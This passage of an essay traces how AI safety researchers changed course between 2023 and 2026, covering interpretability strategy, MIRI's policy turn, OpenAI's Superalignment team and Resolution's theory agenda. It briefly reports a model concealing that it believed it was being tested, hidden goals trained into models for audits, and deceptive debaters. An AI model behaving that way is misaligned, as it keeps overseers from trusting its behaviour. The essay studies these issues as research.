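Difficulty with the old programme also contributed. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to achieve, while translating internal activity into ordinary language is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this translation. The method starts with two copies of a model. The first writes a description of a pattern of internal activity, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone.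 Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original.

Anthropic used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, although Lindsey says the tools aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

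The team hasn't abandoned its older tools or its interest in basic science. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a better way to read out the concepts a model uses partway through solving a problem. Such a method can be useful even if it isn't a step towards a complete explanation.

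### The case for ambitious interpretability

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, an OpenAI researcher published a defence of the old aim, ambitious mechanistic interpretability (AMI). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which its author described as a personal opinion, says that "the reports of AMI's death have been greatly exaggerated". It points to simpler and more faithful accounts of the mechanisms inside networks, including recent work on models in which most of the connections are zero, which makes it easier to trace how the model reaches an answer.

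One of the post's two main arguments for understanding is that it helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one waiting for a chance to deceive may give identical answers in every test. The proxy tasks work poorly in this case, because researchers can't easily score a method for telling the two models apart unless they already know which is which.

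Google DeepMind's partial answer is to train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The team admits that in one such exercise some of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so people could find the goal with little more than a clever search. It also says that techniques for building easily understood models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

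A reader of the OpenAI researcher's post thought full understanding was impossible because a model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader argued that if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, it is hard to see why the aim is ambitious rather than pragmatic. The reader still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different future AI systems.

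*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new strategy by questioning whether researchers can, for long, try both to understand a model and to improve a safety measure, though it accepts that they can do either alone. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and under the new strategy the result has to beat methods that don't require that work. Projects that fail this comparison stop, even if they taught researchers something about the model. The paper's example of what this leads to is the natural language method. Nobody can trace which part of the model's activity led to which part of the description, and the model writing the description may invent thoughts that aren't there.

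This worry is reasonable for a field over several years, but it is less convincing as a description of what Google DeepMind recommends, because the team accepts a successful prediction as a test. Researchers who claim to know why a model deceives people can test their understanding by predicting which small change to its instructions will make it stop, without having to beat another method. The danger is greater in a company that needs working monitors, where a tool that catches more misbehaviour will usually get more staff than one that explains it better.

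New evidence for the ambitious side came in the autumn of 2026, from neurons that researchers had given up on interpreting. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the example that first persuaded many people of superposition, but he now thinks he misread it. He retrained the image model in which it appeared, using an improved design but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new model's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's.

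Language models also look easier to interpret than they did. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and his preliminary estimate is that about 90% have one main role, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He suggests that many neurons seem muddled because they start with one meaning and expand to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

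Two further studies support part of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron added the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Its automatic description, based on the inputs that activate it, didn't mention John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

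These results are promising, but they don't explain a whole model. Cammarata's percentages depend on how much weight he gives to weak activity and on what counts as one job. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how huge numbers of them combine to produce a plan or a lie. Two of the three studies also come from a company whose business is interpretability. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are in wide use.

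If that is right, work on the old aim would be ready much sooner than the two teams assumed. Suppose readable neurons cut the time it needs from ten years to four. With a median AI timeline of five years, its chance of being ready in time would rise from 25% to 57%.

### Timelines and the other causes

A team can abandon a long project because its forecast has changed or because the project's results were disappointing, and outsiders can't tell which. Suppose an ambitious project takes ten years and a practical one takes one. If the ambitious project would be worth eight times as much, the break-even median is three years, so a team with a median of six years should choose it. If poor results then convince the team that the ambitious project would be worth only twice as much, the break-even median rises to nine years, and the team should switch to the practical project even though its forecast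 hasn't changed. It should also switch if the ratio stays at eight but its median falls to two years.

The documents most strongly support disappointment with the old aim as the reason for Google DeepMind's change. The post says so directly, and the team had already published its negative results for sparse autoencoders and its decision to give them less priority before it announced the wider change. The post also lists other obstacles, such as the tendency of networks to compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to find out what the part did.

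The second reason, almost as important as the first, is that the team had better models to study. Models began to behave in ways that safety researchers had only predicted, which gave the team realistic cases to test methods on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post came out, Nanda began with one case that had influenced him, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody could have done that audit two years earlier, whatever they believed about timelines.

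Timelines contributed to the change. The post's closing appeal rests partly on the claim that they are "plausibly relatively short", and the team says that its urgency depends on them. But a new forecast probably didn't prompt the change. The team changed direction during 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland each pushed back their median forecast for AGI by about three years. Unless the team's own timelines got shorter, it was turning to more practical work while AGI seemed to be getting further away. The chance of early AGI had already given the team a reason to prefer quick results, and the disappointments of 2024 removed the main reason not to.

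For Anthropic, the clearest cause is the need for interpretability in current safety work. Lindsey's points about incidents and unreadable reasoning would apply even to someone who expected AGI in 2050, because the models involved are already in use. Fast progress makes both problems worse, since more capable models cause more serious incidents and leave more of their reasoning unwritten, but a team could respond to that progress without any particular view of when AGI will arrive. The update came a few weeks after Lifland's group moved its forecast to 2027, but the shift in priorities had been under way for a year.

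It is harder to tell how much employers' needs influenced the teams. Google DeepMind's team denies that it had to prove itself useful to Google, and says that it has a lot of freedom and that people outside AI companies had already made similar arguments. Outsiders had made such arguments, but the denial is weak evidence because staff would be unlikely to say otherwise in public. Anthropic's document openly includes some of the company's needs among its reasons, such as explaining incidents to the public. Those needs overlap so much with safety that a reader can't tell from the document whether safety or the company's needs mattered more.

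Companies don't all want the same kind of interpretability work, however. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Outside these teams, *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people still work on the old aim.

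How teams respond to the neuron results may eventually show whether they left ambitious interpretability mainly because progress was slow or because timelines were short. If the main reason was slow progress, they are likely to return as the work starts to look quicker, even if they expect AGI soon. If it was short timelines, they are likely to stay away unless the work can produce something useful within a year or two. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is weak evidence that slow progress was the main reason, because it comes when many forecasts of the time to AGI are the shortest they have ever been.

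## How did theorists and other alignment researchers change course?

Interpretability teams chose quicker projects, while alignment theorists went in several directions. One of the theorists' oldest organisations put politics ahead of research in 2023. In 2026, a new organisation raised $160 million to do more theory, partly because its founders thought time was short.

### MIRI's turn to policy

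The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has worked on alignment since about 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and started a second programme with more engineering in 2017. It changed its priorities during 2023. In its *Mission and Strategy Update* of January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably come before research from then on. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

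In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the 2017 research programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent much of the next two years, before ChatGPT came out, looking for a better plan.

MIRI says it chose policy because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was *Time* magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

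Timelines are part of the first reason, but MIRI wasn't reacting to a sudden change in its forecast. "We already had short timelines," MIRI wrote in its update. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some staff think that dangerous AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, the median forecast among most of MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. In the simple model used earlier, a theory that takes ten years to develop has a 46% chance of being ready in time if the median is nine years, compared with 79% if it is thirty. That is a large drop, but a promising theory would still be worth pursuing. MIRI was probably influenced more by its belief that it and the rest of the field had made little progress on the hard parts of the problem.

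MIRI also hoped that policy would give researchers more time. Soares and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current intelligence, and should first find ways to become smarter, such as copying human brains into computers. One commenter objected that this is decades away, while extremely dangerous AI may be only a few years away. MIRI's plan depends on a halt to AI progress long enough for very slow projects to finish, though the objection would be decisive if MIRI expected progress to continue.

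One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI was better at research than at politics. For the next few years, this person thought that persuading decision-makers at AI companies and working out how regulators could measure safety were more promising than hoping for strong regulation. A commenter feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would mainly discourage people from doing technical work. MIRI says its policy efforts are very unlikely to succeed, but thinks every other plan it knows of is even less likely to.

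MIRI went further in May 2024, when it said in its communications strategy that it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. It also planned a short book for the general public. In a later forum comment, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

### Superalignment's four years

In July 2023, while MIRI was losing hope in technical work, OpenAI created a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which the company thought might arrive within the decade, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person,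 test whether people could trust it, and then run it on a very large scale.

Timelines shaped this plan from the start. If a theory would take people ten years to develop, they could not finish it in four, so the team needed AI to do much of the research.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He didn't say that he now expected superintelligence later. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar work, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists him as head of a team there. According to the review, OpenAI still had several safety teams but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment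 agenda.

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, which would have ended in July 2027. That deadline was sensible if the latest forecast from Lifland's group is right, but OpenAI closed the team three years before it.

### Two people who moved

It can be harder to tell why an individual moved. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says the work suits his background and matters more as AI systems gain influence. He had also nearly finished a series of essays on how to solve alignment, and wanted to see what his ideas would involve in practice.

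He gives no date for transformative AI, although his old team's research included Cotra's 2020 forecast. He does say that the job might be the best way for him to help "right now", and he expects Claude to become increasingly superhuman. Someone who expected transformative AI in 2060 probably wouldn't write this, but someone with a median of 2028 or 2038 could, so we can't tell from his account how much his forecast mattered.

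Carlsmith himself raises a serious objection to the new work. Most of the risk from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. He replies that an obedient system could also cause a catastrophe, and that it will often be unclear whether a system is obeying. He also accepts that too many safety researchers may already work at Anthropic.

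Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), worries about the same concentration of talent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in mid-2026, he argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because the companies already have so many that one more adds little. But he had just left government himself, because, he said, it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He also thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, so outsiders who hadn't heard his explanation might easily have assumed that he left because of his timelines.

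### Why Resolution chose theory

In June 2026 Irving and his colleagues launched Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a start-up was already using the name, Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. The organisation combined researchers from AISI's alignment team, which had run a £30 million project to support alignment research, with Timaeus, which had been using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks develop during training. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months. It aims to have 40 to 80 by mid-2028.

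Irving expects superintelligence in two or three years, which could be a reason to run quick experiments on current models. He wants some experiments, but he doubts that they can show what will happen once AI systems are too capable for people to check their work. He gives the example of Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He accepts that more capable models may carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably, but he thinks AI companies depend on this too much.

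A theorist can describe a superintelligent system mathematically before anyone has built one, and then work out whether a training method would still be safe. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope the honest side will usually win. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea with people arguing about physics problems. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that the honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't find it. Superintelligent systems might have the same problem if they were better at building misleading arguments than at refuting them. Researchers can't test this properly with today's models, because the models' debates break down after a few turns.

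Irving knows of no good solution, and thinks the problem could affect other ways of using AI to supervise AI. Researchers who studied only current models could overlook a problem like this. But Barnes found it by experiment, so the case supports Resolution's mixture of theory and experiment better than it supports theory alone.

Resolution would also like asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if developers use enough data and train for long enough. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to find one. Instead, it plans to make simplifying assumptions about training, prove what it can, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

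Resolution's other argument for theory is that AI can speed up theoretical work. Irving expects AI systems to help more with theory than with experiments, because a computer can check a proof. Resolution's founders wrote that coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and that AI had recently settled a well-known mathematical conjecture. AI has solved other famous problems since then, which makes this argument look stronger, but the founders think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

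Combining theory with experiment gives researchers two ways to catch an AI system's mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the ideas it produces are sound, and that every sound idea and a fifth of the unsound ones pass each check. After one check, 36% of the remaining ideas are sound, and after a second, independent check, 74% are.

Irving doesn't think all theory can be ready in time. With a median timeline of three years, a ten-year project would have only a 10% chance of finishing in time. He hopes the missing mathematics is shallow, so that a good definition could bring progress within six months or a year. He thinks shallow results may exist because few people have looked for them. For example, researchers have studied "personas", the clusters of related traits that models learn from human writing, for only a year or two.

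### How timelines shaped the organisation

Irving's doubts about experiments predate his new organisation, Resolution. He recalls disagreeing about them in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI, who thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving also says that AI companies do hardly any theory, which would make extra theorists valuable on any timeline. His forecast explains Resolution's size and heavy reliance on AI better than it explains his preference for theory.

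The founders say no existing theory non-profit has affected how the leading companies train their models, and that doing so within two or three years is immensely difficult. They want different kinds of theorist in one place because separate organisations share ideas slowly. If groups exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence were two and a half years away, they would have only five exchanges. Timaeus's work, for example, might show when in training a developer can best influence a model, and research on scalable oversight might show what to teach it then. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models.

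Resolution's first areas include learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. The founders say that all their bets could fail. Suppose there are six bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. But they all depend on help from AI, so they aren't independent. Suppose each has an 18% chance of success if that help works well and a 2% chance if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance of at least one success is then 41%. With these invented figures, depending on the same tools doesn't greatly weaken the case for working on several areas.

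The interviewer asked Irving whether Resolution would put everything into one bet if timelines became very short. He gave three reasons not to:

- Extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns, so some of it would do more good in other areas.
- People may still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent system.
- Researchers need to know that the organisation won't suddenly drop them and their work.

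The second reason matters to anyone who plans to change projects once the date becomes clear. Forecasters still disagree by more than twenty years, so it may never become clear.

Resolution's funding also made its size possible. The $160 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Confirmation of the grant came six weeks after the first conversation, which is fast for a funder whose process Cotra had thought unsuited to large, quick grants. The founders say donors have more money for AI safety than before and expect much more to follow, so a similar group with the same timelines might not have found this much money a few years earlier.

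The founders are not confident that AI will speed up their research enough, even if it has no hidden goals. Some mistakes are hard to catch, especially about which questions to pursue. Irving adds that AI companies can recover from most failures to make a model more capable, because they notice the weakness and try again. But they may not get a second attempt if they fail to align a superintelligent system.

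Companies might also fail to adopt a safe training method. Irving thinks such a method might be two to ten times slower than an unsafe one, and companies racing each other would be reluctant to use it. This is one reason he wants governments and companies to slow AI development now. He and MIRI chose different work, but their positions are closer than that difference suggests.

### Theorists who kept a long-term agenda

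Resolution also has a team that continues the kind of agent foundations research MIRI cut back. Its first members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are studying how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and whether game theory needs better foundations.

Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that agent foundations work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he thinks the same of most AI safety work. He generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. He continues the work because he thinks people need a fundamentally better understanding of minds before they can build superintelligence safely. He says that AI developers, unlike engineers in most fields, can't reason precisely about situations they haven't seen.

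Curiosity is another reason for Gillen, who finds the questions interesting in themselves and thinks that researchers without it easily drift away from the deepest confusions. The team joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up its work, though Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help. He had worried that research on automation might make AI more capable and leave less time.

Gillen and MIRI agree that delay matters more than technical research, but they chose different work. Both choices can make sense. An experienced theorist may have little to add to a political campaign, and if the campaign succeeds, somebody will have to use the extra time to develop the theory. Wentworth also kept his long-term agenda, but he relies less on delay because he hopes for useful results along the way.

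### What counts of the field can show

Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work appears to have grown faster than technical research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025, while the number in non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The organisations it lists under agent foundations had 17 people in 2022 and 8 in 2025, and MIRI's departure from technical research accounts for the whole fall.

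Much of the growth in policy work may have had little to do with researchers' timelines. The European AI Office, AISI and its American counterpart, all founded in 2023 or 2024, account for 85 of the 500 people. Governments created these jobs, and many of the people who took them may never have considered alignment research.

The estimates are also rough. The analysis estimates each organisation's size from its website, LinkedIn and its publications, and assumes the size hasn't changed since the organisation was founded. It also puts each technical organisation in a single category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic are under interpretability, and it can't show anyone there moving to another research area. It includes few people who work alone, and omits Wentworth. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested the true total might be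 50–100% higher.

Arb Research's yearly review, which divides the field by type of research, estimates that more than 500 people adjust models' behaviour by training them on their outputs. This is almost as many people as the other analysis counts in all technical safety research, because the review includes staff who train the companies' commercial models. Its entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30–60 people work on that approach, compared with 100–200 on the older aim of reverse-engineering networks. Google DeepMind's team had only just announced its change of strategy, so these figures are a baseline for measuring a shift.

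The review is hard to compare with earlier editions because its researchers spent only about two hours on each entry and reorganised the categories between 2024 and 2025. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, the main division used to be between controlling models and understanding them, and now depends on whether researchers look inside the model. The review also leaves out policy, so a theorist who moved into policy would no longer appear in it.

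Better counts still wouldn't show why researchers changed course. Between 2022 and 2026, many timeline forecasts became shorter, but funding also grew, companies and governments hired more people, and models became more useful as research subjects and as research assistants. A theorist who started building monitoring tools in 2025 could have been responding to any of these changes.

The timing of researchers' moves could help show what caused them. If researchers closely follow forecasts like Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, fewer should have switched to quick projects in 2025, when the forecast dates got later, and more in 2026. More funding and better models would have encouraged moves in both years. Testing this would require dating many individual moves and allowing for the months it takes to find a new job.

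MIRI's poll asked researchers only when they expected AI to arrive. Another survey could ask what they would work on if they expected it twenty years later. The answers might be unreliable, since people may forget their reasons, as Lifland did for one of his own forecasts.

Published accounts have a different bias, because organisations write them partly to attract staff and money. MIRI's update and Resolution's announcements both include invitations to apply for jobs. A student who drops a theory project has no similar reason to explain why, and people seldom announce that their timelines have shortened by ten years if they carry on with the same work.
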